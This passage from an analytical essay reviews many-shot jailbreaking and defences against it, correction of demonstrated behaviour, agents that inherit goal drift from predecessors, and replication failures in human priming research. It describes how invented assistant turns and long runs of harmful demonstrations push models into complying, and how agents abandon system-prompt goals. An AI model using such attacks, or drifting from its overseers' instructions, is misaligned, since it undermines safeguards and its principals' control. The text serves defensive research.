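If ordinary safety training mostly lowers a prior, it might be better to train the model's response to demonstrations directly. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. These included long runs of bad demonstrations followed by a proper reply, as well as ordinary conversations and number puzzles.

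They also tested a change to the input format. Chat software inserts special markers to show where each turn starts and who wrote it. A provider can strip such markers from users' messages, so that an invented assistant turn looks less like a real one.

The table shows the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest runs of bad demonstrations (28 to 48 examples).

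| Test set | No defence | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insulting the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Fine-tuning worked on all four sets. Stripping the markers was enough for harmful questions but not for insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that stripping the markers worked partly because a small model has trouble recognising a conversation without them. A more capable model might still recognise it.

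The undefended model's results also show that a test without demonstrations can be misleading. Without demonstrations, 98% of its replies in the insult set and 95% in the first set of harmful questions were appropriate, so the two defaults looked about equally strong. After four demonstrations, the figures were 58% and 96%, so politeness was far easier to reverse than refusal.

Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the starting probability of bad replies but didn't change how quickly it rose with more examples, as a change of prior would. In the 2025 experiments, fine-tuning flattened the rise and on some test sets eliminated it. This is closer to reducing γ, the strength of the evidence in the dose formula, than to lowering b, the default leaning. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the result to the training examples that lacked the standard markers. Without those examples,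 the resistance didn't extend beyond the kinds of attack in the training set.

The fine-tuned model had probably kept its ability to insult people but learned that a long run of bad replies is poor evidence of how it should reply. It could still learn from other examples, since it did as well as before on a puzzle that required working out a rule from the context.

Fine-tuning made the model's replies worse in ordinary conversation. When Claude compared replies to real chat conversations, it preferred the original model's in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 22%. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. The decline was fairly small, because the judges found its replies just as appropriate when they saw them alone, and its MT-Bench score fell only from 7.85 to 7.73. The fine-tuned model also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. The researchers also tried steering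 the model's internal state, but every version was either too weak to help or disrupted normal learning from context.

The tests covered one small model and contexts of at most 8,192 tokens, and the larger uncertainty is whether the results hold in longer contexts. For one set of harmful questions, the researchers project that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which fits easily in current models' context windows.

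### The arithmetic of reversal

The dose formula can be extended to a context with N demonstrations of a behaviour and M counter-demonstrations. The extension is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

```
log odds  =  b  +  γ(N − M)(N + M)^(−α)
```

The net evidence is N − M, and each example counts for less as the total N + M grows. When M = 0, the formula reduces to the original one. The table uses the earlier values (b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5) and starts from 64 demonstrations.

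| Counter-demonstrations | Log odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 1 | 3.8 | 98% |
| 8 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 16 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 26 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 32 | −0.7 | 32% |
| 48 | −2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | −4.0 | 2% |

Even odds require 64 − M = 4√(64 + M), which gives M ≈ 26. Far fewer than 64 counter-demonstrations are needed because the model's default already favours the behaviour they demonstrate. With no default leaning (b = 0), it would take 64, and with an equally strong default towards the original demonstrated behaviour (b = 4), it would take about 118. The effect of the same 64 examples could therefore seem easy or hard to reverse, depending on what the model does without them.

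Even odds are also a low standard for safety. In the main example, it takes 53 counter-demonstrations to bring the behaviour below 5%.

The formula assumes that a counter-demonstration is as informative as a demonstration. Dai and Patel ran the nearest published test, which mixed harmful and harmless demonstrations. The harmless ones reduced compliance with harmful requests most in Gemma-4-31B. Dai and Patel's estimate for that model implies that 64 harmless demonstrations would subtract about 0.8 from the log odds of complying, whereas 64 counter-demonstrations subtract 8 in the illustration.

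This doesn't show that counter-demonstrations are weak in general. The opposite of complying with a harmful request is refusing one, and a helpful answer about holiday plans gives little indication of how the model handles dangerous questions. Dai and Patel also usually put the harmless examples first, where they turned out to have less effect.

The effect of demonstrations also depended on the model's training. Harmless examples of helpfulness made an intermediate version of OLMo-3.1-32B more willing to comply with harmful requests, and DPO removed this side effect. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied with up to 128 demonstrations, so the behaviour of safety-trained models is not always easy to reverse.

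### Does the latest example count most?

For many models, it matters whether the 26 counter-demonstrations come before or after the 64 demonstrations, but the formula doesn't account for this. Dai and Patel found a strong recency bias, in which later demonstrations had more influence than earlier ones. Order also matters when the examples don't conflict. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* cites earlier work in which reordering changed accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 15% in either direction.

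In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, reordering the demonstrations did not change the average effect, but for half of the individual prompts it changed the log odds by more than 1, or about 23 percentage points near even odds. When the researchers disabled the 24 attention heads that cancel the influence of recent demonstrations, the model favoured whichever label came last.

Memory for facts can show the reverse bias. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models values that were repeatedly updated and asked for either the first or the latest. In every model, old values interfered with recall of new ones more than new values interfered with recall of old ones, by a large margin (1.73 standard deviations). People typically show the opposite pattern. But recalling a value is a different task from continuing a behaviour, so a model that mistakes an old blood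 pressure reading for the latest one may still copy the manner of the most recent reply.

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that when two sources in a prompt disagreed, models followed explicit signs of which was newer better than statements about which was more reliable. They did better still when the newer source came later in the prompt. It therefore seems sensible to try to reverse a behaviour by putting the correction last and saying that it replaces what came before.

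One defence against harmful demonstrations uses the position of a counter-demonstration. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's final question. It reports that this greatly reduced the success of many-shot jailbreak attacks on open-weight and commercial models and preserved performance on general and long-context tests. In the illustration, by contrast, a single counter-demonstration against 64 lowers the probability by less than half a percentage point.

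Chen and colleagues explain the result by changes in the models' internal states. In two small models, the internal state at the end of a fixed harmful question moved from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones as harmful demonstrations were added, and had crossed over completely by 16 demonstrations. They propose that the safe example moves the state back, and that its effect is unusually strong because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region.

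Part of this explanation can't be right. These models process text from left to right, so an example that comes after the question cannot change the internal state at the question. Any correction has to take place in the text that follows. The practical result doesn't depend on the theory. A simpler explanation is that the final example prompts a behaviour that is already the model's default. Ding and colleagues' scripted exchange, which restored the usual assistant style after long coding sessions, also prompted a default behaviour. One example of a behaviour that the model normally avoids would probably not work as well.

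### New instructions against a long history

Unlike a counter-demonstration, an instruction can state explicitly that the old pattern no longer applies. This can be very effective against a short history, as when a system message eliminated the broad misalignment that eight harmful examples had caused in Gemini. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) tested new instructions against much longer histories. A small model, Phi-3.5-mini, followed one pattern for about 20,000 tokens before the user told it to do something incompatible. There were 20 conversations of each kind.

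| Established pattern | New instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean English | Use modern slang | 100% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Give only the answer | 100% |
| Answering a country with its capital | Answer with its currency | 95% |
| A code in which A means apple | A now means ant | 95% |
| 500-word essays | Reply in one word | 45% |
| Logs in JSON, a data format | Use a table | 25% |
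| Ordinary description | Avoid the letter "e" | 5% |

The 66.4% average combines near-perfect results with near-total failures. The capitals are the closest to demonstrations, since each earlier answer showed the same rule, and one sentence almost always replaced that rule. Liao's model also changed its manner of speaking easily. It changed its format or usual length less easily, perhaps because the first few characters of a JSON log make the rest of the log very likely.

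The history may not be the cause of some of the failures. Language models find it hard to write without the letter "e" even in a fresh chat, so the comparison needs a success rate for each instruction with no history.

In programming conversations of about 8,000 tokens, the same model kept to the old approach in 41.5% of cases after the user asked for a new one. The rate ranged from 12% for fixing a security flaw to 76% for replacing the program's whole design. Repetition alone was harder to overcome. When an outdated value appeared about 100 times in the context and the current value appeared once, near the end, the model reported the current value only 27% of the time. Liao's remedy, which combines extra training with a rule that reduces attention to older turns, raised this to 78%, but it raised the average in the instruction tests only to 74.3%.

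*Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that new instructions had less effect in longer conversations. Users asked for a different style after 5, 16 or 24 turns, and a judge model scored how well the later replies matched the new style, minus how well they matched the old one. With an ordinary written instruction, Qwen3-30B scored 0.44 across all lengths and 0.34 at 24 turns, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.18 and 0.96. On average, replies at 24 turns still matched the new style better than the old one, but the margin was about a fifth smaller than across all lengths. Two methods that steered the models internally produced larger shifts in style, but both also became less effective at 24 turns and lowered the judged quality of the replies.

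### Agents that inherit someone else's history

An agent may have to follow its instructions while its history shows an agent ignoring them. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to care about the environment. No stock served both goals. The researchers measured drift at each step as:

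```
drift  =  0.5  −  0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget
```

If the agent has invested all its money, this is the share held in the wrong stocks, from zero (perfect adherence) to one (complete reversal).

Over 30 steps of this pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models, all from 2025, showed essentially no drift. The researchers then had each newer model take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted over 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the pressure on their own, but they adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift and generally increased it. Models that reason before they act did better. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it.

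This is evidence about actions, the fourth rung of the ladder of depth, and the histories worked much like demonstrations. But the newer models inherited a portfolio as well as a conversation. An agent that bought only profitable stocks from then on would still have a high drift score until it sold the environmental ones. In a related test, where the goal changed partway through, many models put new money into the right stocks but left the old holdings alone. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt was explicit that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Giving a new agent the same portfolio without the conversation would show how much of the drift came from the conversation.

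A hospital simulation supports the same conclusion. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure to put the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. Menon and colleagues think models most likely recovered better here than in the portfolio task because the hospital task is simpler. An agent can reorder a queue in one step, while correcting a portfolio means deciding what to sell. A preference for treating the sickest patients can't explain the better results, since it would have made recovery harder.

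How consistently a model followed its system prompt poorly predicted whether it would resist drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether new instructions could override the influence of an agent's earlier actions. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then they changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions. A model passed if it moved almost entirely to the new goal over the next ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed. The thinking version of Sonnet, which reasons before acting, mostly passed, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

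The difference between the two versions of Sonnet suggests that reasoning can make a model less likely to continue its own past behaviour, perhaps because it lets the model check its instructions again. But the test was unusually severe. The researchers edited the original system prompt without telling the model, so it saw 15 steps of its own work that contradicted an instruction apparently in force all along. The new goal was at the start of the context, before the old behaviour, and stakeholders argued against the change in their messages. Announcing the new goal in a message after the fifteenth step would be a fairer test of whether a plain instruction can override the model's past behaviour.

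## What did psychology learn when human priming studies were repeated?

Other teams have so far repeated very few of the experiments on language models. Social psychology was once in a similar position with priming, the effect of an incidental cue on a person's later response. Psychologists had published hundreds of experiments in which a few words or a picture seemed to change how people judged a stranger, voted or walked. When other laboratories repeated the best-known ones with more participants, nearly all the effects vanished, though other psychological effects replicated easily under the same conditions.

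### Old age and walking speed

The most famous experiment appeared in 1996, in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, by John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows. They gave students sets of scrambled words to arrange into sentences. Half the students got sets that included words associated with old age. As the students left, somebody with a stopwatch secretly timed their walk down the corridor, and those who had read the old-age words were slower. Bargh and colleagues proposed that the words activated a stereotype of old people, which includes slowness, and that this made the students walk more slowly without noticing.

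Psychologists usually report the size of such a difference as Cohen's d:

```
d  =  (mean of primed group − mean of control group) / standard deviation
```

The standard deviation measures how much people in a group differ from one another. On an IQ test it is about 15 points, so a treatment that raised IQ by 15 points would have a d of 1. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critical history of this research, gives a d of 1.04 for the first walking experiment and 0.79 for a repeat published with it in the same article. With a d of 1, a randomly chosen primed student would walk more slowly than a randomly chosen unprimed one 76% of the time.

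Each experiment had only 30 students, which makes d very imprecise. Its standard error is roughly 2/√N, or 0.37 when N is 30, so chance can easily move the estimate by 0.7 in either direction. With two groups of 15, the estimated d must be about 0.75 or more to be statistically significant, meaning that a difference this large would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Researchers who run experiments of this size and publish only the significant ones will therefore report large effects, however small the true effect is.

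### Sensors and expectations

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels, timing them with hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The experimenters didn't know which students had received the old-age words. Primed students took 6.27 seconds to walk down the corridor and the others took 6.39, so if anything the primed students were slightly faster. A sample of 120 is large enough to rule out an effect size near 1, but not one of 0.2.

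Doyen and colleagues then tested whether experimenters' expectations could cause the effect. Ten new experimenters each tested five students, and this time they knew who had received the old-age words. The researchers told half of the experimenters that primed students would walk slowly and the other half that they would walk fast, and sent them an actor who behaved as predicted. The experimenters also timed the walks by hand because they believed the sensors were unreliable.

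| What the experimenter expected | Timed by | Primed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

When experimenters expected slow walking, primed students did walk more slowly. When experimenters expected fast walking, their stopwatch times showed the primed students as 0.63 seconds faster, although the sensors detected almost no difference. An experimenter timing by hand can therefore record a priming effect when people's walking speed has barely changed.

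Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the experimenters' expectations both contributed. But the words may have had no direct effect on the students, because the experimenters knew who had received the old-age words and may have treated those students differently. The experiment was also small, with about 25 students for each expectation, so its positive result deserves as much caution as the original study's.

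Bargh replied that the original experimenter had not known which students were primed. If so, the experimenter's expectations are a poor explanation of the 1996 result, but that doesn't explain why the first Brussels experiment failed. Bargh suggested that Doyen and colleagues had used too many old-age words, had drawn attention to walking, or had tested Belgians who might not associate age with slowness. According to Replication Index, the Brussels group ran another experiment to address Bargh's objections and again found no effect.

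In 1998, Dijksterhuis and colleagues had already compared old-age words with neutral words in two experiments and found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither of them significant. Few readers took this as a failed replication, because the article was about a tendency to walk faster after thinking of one particular old person. Replication Index pooled 15 tests of old-age priming published by 2012 and, after correcting for unpublished failures, estimated an average d of 0.42 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.71). If the true effect were 0.42, two experiments with 30 students each would both reach significance only about 4% of the time.

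### A flag and a vote

Carter, Ferguson and Hassin (2011) made the boldest claim about durability in *A Single Exposure to the American Flag Shifts Support Toward Republicanism*. During the 2008 US presidential election, they surveyed people online about their voting intentions and showed some of them a small American flag in the corner of the survey. Compared with people who saw no flag, those who saw it said they were more likely to vote for the Republican, John McCain, and were later more likely to report having done so. Eight months after seeing the flag, they were also less satisfied with President Obama's performance.

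Carter, Pandey and colleagues (2020) explain in *Has the Effect of the American Flag on Political Attitudes Declined* that they had assumed the flag changed what people said they would do, their stated intention changed their vote, and having voted for McCain made them less satisfied with Obama eight months later. They didn't mean that the prime itself lasted eight months. A language model's own replies can similarly preserve a behaviour after the demonstrations are gone.

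The chain can't start unless the flag has an immediate effect. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested for one in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project that repeated tests of 13 psychological effects in 36 samples. They used the materials from the 2011 paper's second experiment, in which people estimated the time of day in photographs, some of which included flags, and then answered questions about political issues. The original effect size (d) was 0.50. Among 4,896 people in the United States, it was 0.03, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10. The flag task came at a random point among the other tasks, and the effect was no larger in people who did it first.

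The flag researchers then pooled nearly all their own studies, published or not. Across 33 studies with 9,656 participants, the average effect was 0.04, which was not significantly different from zero. In the studies from before 2011, however, it was 0.14, which was significant. Carter and colleagues estimate that the effect started at about 0.20 in 2006 and shrank by 0.027 a year. They suggest that it shrank because Americans associated the flag with Republicans less under President Obama than under President Bush.

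On this estimate, the effect would have reached zero around the end of 2013, just after Klein and colleagues collected their data. Their null result therefore can't show whether the effect had faded or never existed. A few things suggest it never existed. The early studies were small and had no fixed rule for when to stop collecting data, and the downward trend was no longer significant after correcting for whether a study took place online. Carter and colleagues think it more likely that the effect faded, but accept that the early results may have been flukes. Either way, the published effect was far too large. Reliably detecting a d of 0.14 takes about 1,600 people, and the second experiment of 2011 had 70.

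### Hostile words and an ambiguous man

Walking speed and voting are only distantly related to reading a word or seeing a flag. Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer had made a more modest claim in 1979, that people who have just read hostile phrases judge a stranger as more hostile. Participants unscrambled phrases, then read about a man called Ronald, whose behaviour was ambiguous, and rated him. The hostile phrases raised ratings of his hostility by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

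In 2018, 26 laboratories repeated this experiment and found an average difference of 0.07 points. Only one laboratory found a significant effect. Wyer had approved the methods in advance but objected to one change, the use of large lecture halls, where participants might be distracted.

McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021) therefore tested the effect again under more favourable conditions in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*. Almost all of the 29 research teams tested people in person in a laboratory. They ran a close replication, following the original method as closely as possible, and a second version with phrases and a story that each team had written and tested for its own participants. The control group saw no hostile phrases, whereas the original control group had seen a few.

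The close replication gave a d of 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.22, and the second version gave 0.06. Neither differed significantly from zero. A small effect is still possible, but a researcher would need nearly 4,000 participants to detect a true d of 0.09 reliably.

McCarthy and colleagues also included two checks that were almost certain to find a difference if people answered carefully. People who called reading a hobby reported reading more books, and men reported being about 8 centimetres taller than women (d = 1.61 in the close replication). The results of the 1996 experiment implied that a word puzzle affected walking speed about two thirds as strongly as sex affects height.

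### Seventy close replications

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, searched for every close replication of social priming, where a subtle cue changes people's judgements, attitudes or behaviour. A full search is more informative than a few famous failures, which might reflect bad luck or sceptics picking easy targets. They found 70 replications of 49 findings. The effect was smaller than in the original in 94% of the replications, and only 17% were significant in the original direction, although the original researchers had reported all 49 findings as significant. The average effect size (d) fell from 0.72 to 0.14, while the average number of participants rose from 63 to 434.

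Success depended almost entirely on who did the repeating.

| Who repeated the study | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team with at least one original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

Zero out of 52 is about what we would expect if none of the effects were real. Chance alone would produce a significant result in the predicted direction 2.5% of the time, or an average of 1.3 times in 52 attempts, and about a quarter of sets of 52 would have none. If the true d were 0.40, a study with the median sample of 126 people would detect it about 60% of the time, so independent teams should have had dozens of successes.

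Some defenders of priming suggest that the original researchers have skills that others lack. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replication attempts, so those skills would have to be very rare.

Selection is a simpler explanation. Researchers who repeat their own experiment may be more likely to publish it when it works, and they have more reason to prefer an analysis that makes it work. Preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data, limits the choice of analysis. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the 43 others. But most of the preregistered replications probably came from independent teams, so these figures don't isolate the effect of preregistration.

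The independent teams tested 35 of the findings and may have chosen ones they already doubted. The review is therefore very strong evidence against those 35 but weaker evidence against priming in general.

### The case from 351 studies

The best evidence for priming comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled 351 studies of whether primes such as words about achievement, money or God affect what people do. The average effect size (d) was 0.37. It was similar whether or not the prime named a behaviour, and across experimental methods.

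Journals prefer significant results, so Dai and colleagues tested how much this could have inflated the average effect. Such tests can estimate, for example, how far the average would fall if significant results were several times as likely to be published as non-significant ones. The effect remained stable in their tests, and they concluded that it was robust to this bias.

Critics answer that the tests can't correct a badly distorted literature. But if priming never worked, only about one experiment in 40 would come out significant in the predicted direction by chance. If all 351 studies were significant results selected from a larger number, researchers would have had to run about 14,000 experiments and leave nearly all of them unpublished. That is hard to believe, which counts in favour of Dai and colleagues.

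But researchers can also turn a null result into a significant one by measuring several outcomes and reporting the best, leaving out participants whose data don't fit, or adding people until the result is significant. In simulations published in 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn found that four such choices together raised the rate of false positives from 5% to about 61%. If half of those false positives were in the predicted direction, 351 successes would take only about 1,200 experiments. Corrections for unpublished studies don't necessarily remove this distortion. Mac Giolla and colleagues note that how well the corrections work depends on how common such practices were, which nobody knows.

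Preregistered studies provide a more direct test because preregistration makes most of these practices difficult. Replication Index reports that the preregistered studies in Dai and colleagues' collection had an average d of 0.02. Dai and colleagues also summarise an earlier meta-analysis of money priming, which found an average of 0.31 across 246 effects. The effect was significant in both published and unpublished reports but not in preregistered ones.

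This is more persuasive than the statistical corrections, because preregistration prevents much of the suspected bias, while a correction depends on a guess about how large the bias was. The comparison isn't perfect, since most preregistered studies were replications of particular findings and the other studies covered a wider range. Some of the 351 studies may well have measured real effects, but an average of 0.37 is not good evidence that any particular one did.

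### Hidden moderators and bored participants

Joseph Cesario, and separately Wolfgang Stroebe and Fritz Strack, argued in 2014 that priming depends on many moderators (conditions that strengthen or weaken an effect) that psychologists don't yet understand. For example, a word may have different associations in another country or decade. On this view, a failed replication may show only that an unknown moderator had changed, and following the original procedure exactly could even make failure more likely if the materials no longer have the same meaning.

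A hidden moderator is a reasonable explanation for one failure, but to explain 52, it would have to have blocked the effect every time. People can also use this explanation to defend any claim against any evidence, unless they say in advance when the effect should appear. When Klein and colleagues tested the flag effect, the researchers who first reported it suggested possible moderators, such as how strongly people identified as American, but none made a significant difference.

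Hidden moderators should also make results vary more than chance would predict, because local conditions would make an effect strong in some laboratories and absent in others. In Klein and colleagues' project, the flag results varied no more than expected by chance. Across all 13 effects, the choice of effect accounted for about 75% of the variation in effect sizes, and the choice of sample for less than 1%. Chance could also account for virtually all the variation among independent replications in Mac Giolla and colleagues' review.

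A moderator that has changed everywhere would leave no such trace. Carter and colleagues' account of the flag therefore remains possible, since its political meaning could have changed across the whole country at once.

Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, blame the replications themselves for priming's "dismal" record in projects with many laboratories. They count one success in 17 attempts, and they don't trust that success. Other findings in social psychology have also done badly, with only four clear successes in 36 large projects, and Baumeister and colleagues doubt that so much of the field is wrong.

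Baumeister and colleagues suspect that participants in large replication projects aren't paying enough attention. Researchers testing their own theory have a strong incentive to keep participants absorbed in the task, while someone who contributes one sample out of thirty to a replication gains little from the extra effort. Large replications often have to discard 20% to 40% of their data, and some report that their manipulation didn't change the state it was meant to change. A study can't test the effects of sadness, for example, if it fails to make participants sad.

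The hostile priming study partly fits this description. McCarthy and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants, some for failing an attention check. They excluded a larger share of the hostile group than of the control group (38% against 30% in the close replication), which could have made the groups less comparable. Their successful checks on height and reading also don't show that the hostile phrases made anyone think about hostility.

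But inattention is a poor explanation for the flag result, because the same people showed very strong anchoring in the same sessions. Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to move towards a number just mentioned. Baumeister and colleagues would say that it is a quick mental reaction that needs little engagement, but Bargh and others had presented priming as automatic too, and sometimes used cues too brief to see. If priming works only in highly motivated people, it is a much narrower effect than the one that became famous.

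Baumeister and colleagues also found that replications did better when they included live social interaction. None of the complete failures included any, while most of the full and partial successes did. They take this as support for their view, since people are more engaged when they deal with another person. But live contact can also let an experimenter's expectations influence a participant, as the second Brussels experiment suggests, so the pattern could mean that the successes were less well controlled.

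### Is the design to blame?

Jeffrey Sherman and Andrew Rivers pointed to a different weakness, the experimental design. Most social priming experiments compare different people and measure each person once, while the priming experiments that replicate well usually test the same person many times, with and without the cue. Sherman and Rivers argue that this difference in design largely explains why "cognitive" priming is reliable and "social" priming is not.

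The statistics support them on how much design matters. Suppose that a cue speeds up responses by 30 milliseconds. People's average speeds differ with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and one person's responses vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 150. The size of the effect also varies a little between people, with a standard deviation of 15. The standard errors of the two designs are:

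```
different people, one response each:        √[ 2 × (100² + 150²) / n ]

same people, 50 responses with the cue
and 50 without:                             √[ (15² + 2 × 150²/50) / n ]
```

In the first formula, n is the number of people in each group, and in the second it is the total. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the first design needs about 1,100 people and the second about a dozen. The second design compares each person with themselves, which removes differences in average speed between people, and averages over 50 responses, which removes most of the remaining noise. A real effect could therefore look unreliable for years if everyone studied it with the first design and a few dozen participants.

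This is a better defence of the idea of priming than of the original experiments. If the measurements were so noisy, small studies should have failed most of the time, and their near-perfect published record is even harder to explain without selection. The large replications also had enough people to overcome a lot of noise. Noise in the outcome reduces d by increasing the standard deviation, but it wouldn't reduce a substantial effect to 0.002.

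An effect can also replicate when the comparison is between different people. In Klein and colleagues' anchoring tests, each person saw either a high or a low number and gave one estimate per question. The effect sizes (d) for the four questions ranged from 1.17 to 2.42, and the effect was significant in every sample.

### Related words

Semantic priming, in which people recognise a word faster after a related one, is the kind of priming that replicates best. Mac Giolla and colleagues give the example of "doctor", which people recognise faster after "nurse" than after "cat". The usual explanation is that words with related meanings are linked in memory, so reading "nurse" partly activates "doctor", and the reader then needs less evidence to recognise it. Social priming starts with the same activation but adds a second step, in which the activated idea changes what a person does.

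In a typical experiment, participants see a word, then a string of letters, and decide whether the string is a real word. Each participant does this hundreds of times. The benefit is usually tens of milliseconds, far too small to notice in daily life.

The largest test is a preregistered project by Erin Buchanan and colleagues, with about 25,000 participants in 19 languages. It found semantic priming overall, with some variation between languages. There is also good evidence for priming by words shown too briefly to see. A 2009 meta-analysis, which Dai and colleagues also summarise, found an average d of 0.80 across 88 effects. Small studies didn't report significantly larger effects than big ones, which would have been a sign that journals were publishing only significant results.

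Semantic priming is reliable but brief. The second word usually comes within a second or two of the first, and the advantage tends to shrink or disappear after a few seconds or when unrelated words come in between. It can last longer when people have to think about what the words mean, but only over a handful of items, not for months. In their flag studies of social priming, Carter and colleagues favoured main measures taken soon after people saw the flag, because psychologists generally assume that a prime's direct effects can fade within a couple of minutes.

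### What the robust effects had in common

Five features separate semantic priming from the findings that failed.

1. Repeated measures. Each person responds many times with and without the cue. Students in the walking experiment walked down the corridor once after the word puzzle.
2. A close link between cue and response. "Nurse" and "doctor" are related in meaning, and the task is to recognise a word. To get from "old" to slow walking, a student has to call up a stereotype, pick out slowness from everything else in it and turn that into movement.
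3. A short delay. The response comes within seconds, before other thoughts and events can interfere. An effect that appears months later needs something to preserve it, such as a vote, and every link in that chain needs its own evidence.
4. Independent replication. People with no stake in the original result have obtained it again, preferably with a preregistered plan and a large sample.
5. A plausible effect size. The effect is no larger than one would expect from such a small cue, and the study is large enough to measure it.

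These features aren't equally important. Anchoring replicates very well with a single response to each question, so repeated measures can't be essential. Hostile priming failed to replicate despite a fairly close link and a short delay. Independent replication is the test of a finding, and the other four features help predict whether it will pass.

They are still useful for a finding that nobody has repeated. In 2011, nobody had independently tried to replicate the flag effect. It relied on a remote link between a picture and a vote, and the boldest version of the claim involved an eight-month delay. Its immediate effect was also estimated at 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.99, so the original data were compatible with almost no effect.

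## Which findings about language models would pass the same tests?

Clearing the context resets a language model exactly, so a researcher can ask it the same question hundreds of times, with and without a set of demonstrations, and practice or boredom won't affect the answers. This improves on the repeated-measures design used in semantic priming studies, because psychologists can't reset a person between trials.

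Demonstrations also differ from the cues that failed in psychology. The walking experiment depended on students not noticing that their word puzzle was related to old age. Eight curt replies openly show how the next reply should look, which makes them much closer to an instruction than to a flag in the corner of a survey. A large immediate effect is therefore plausible, and the failure of social priming is no reason to doubt it. Claims that go beyond imitation are riskier, such as the claim that eight answers about money change a model's values, or that the change lasts.

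A researcher who collects 640 answers from Gemini has one subject, not the 640 a psychologist would have after questioning 640 people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that one model's answers all come from the same weights and training history. Treating them as separate participants makes the results look more precise than they are.

### What 640 answers are worth

Ten answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so the tenth adds less information than an answer to a new question would. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

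```
ρ                =  variance between questions / total variance
design effect    =  1 + (m − 1)ρ
effective sample =  number of answers / design effect
```

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ is the within-question correlation. The correlation is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if they are identical. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to AI safety tests.

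Suppose a model answers 64 questions 10 times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 640 answers carry as much information as 640/5.5, or about 116, independent ones. If 30% of the answers are misaligned, the margin of error is plus or minus 8 percentage points, rather than the 4 calculated by treating all 640 answers as independent. Sampling more answers per question barely helps, because even infinitely many would not raise the effective sample above 64/0.5 = 128, whereas doubling the number of questions would raise it to 233.

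Answers to the same prompt can be substantially correlated in real tests. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention, measured a correlation of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt. This reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 answers to 407.

This correction is too harsh for a comparison that uses the same questions in both conditions. If a question always draws bad answers, with or without demonstrations, its contribution cancels out. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation in the effect between questions and between sets of demonstrations. Liu and colleagues handled this well in their experiments on bad advice by averaging repeated answers to each question, then estimating the uncertainty from the variation across both questions and sets. All ten sets agreed in direction, which would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.002, if there were no effect. When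 they merged similar questions on the strict list into 16 families, the gaps were still 28 points for finance and 27 for sports.

Large effects usually survive such corrections, but small ones often don't. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, found that the way a question framed an issue still clearly affected models' answers after correction, while several small effects of a fictional person's race or age did not survive.

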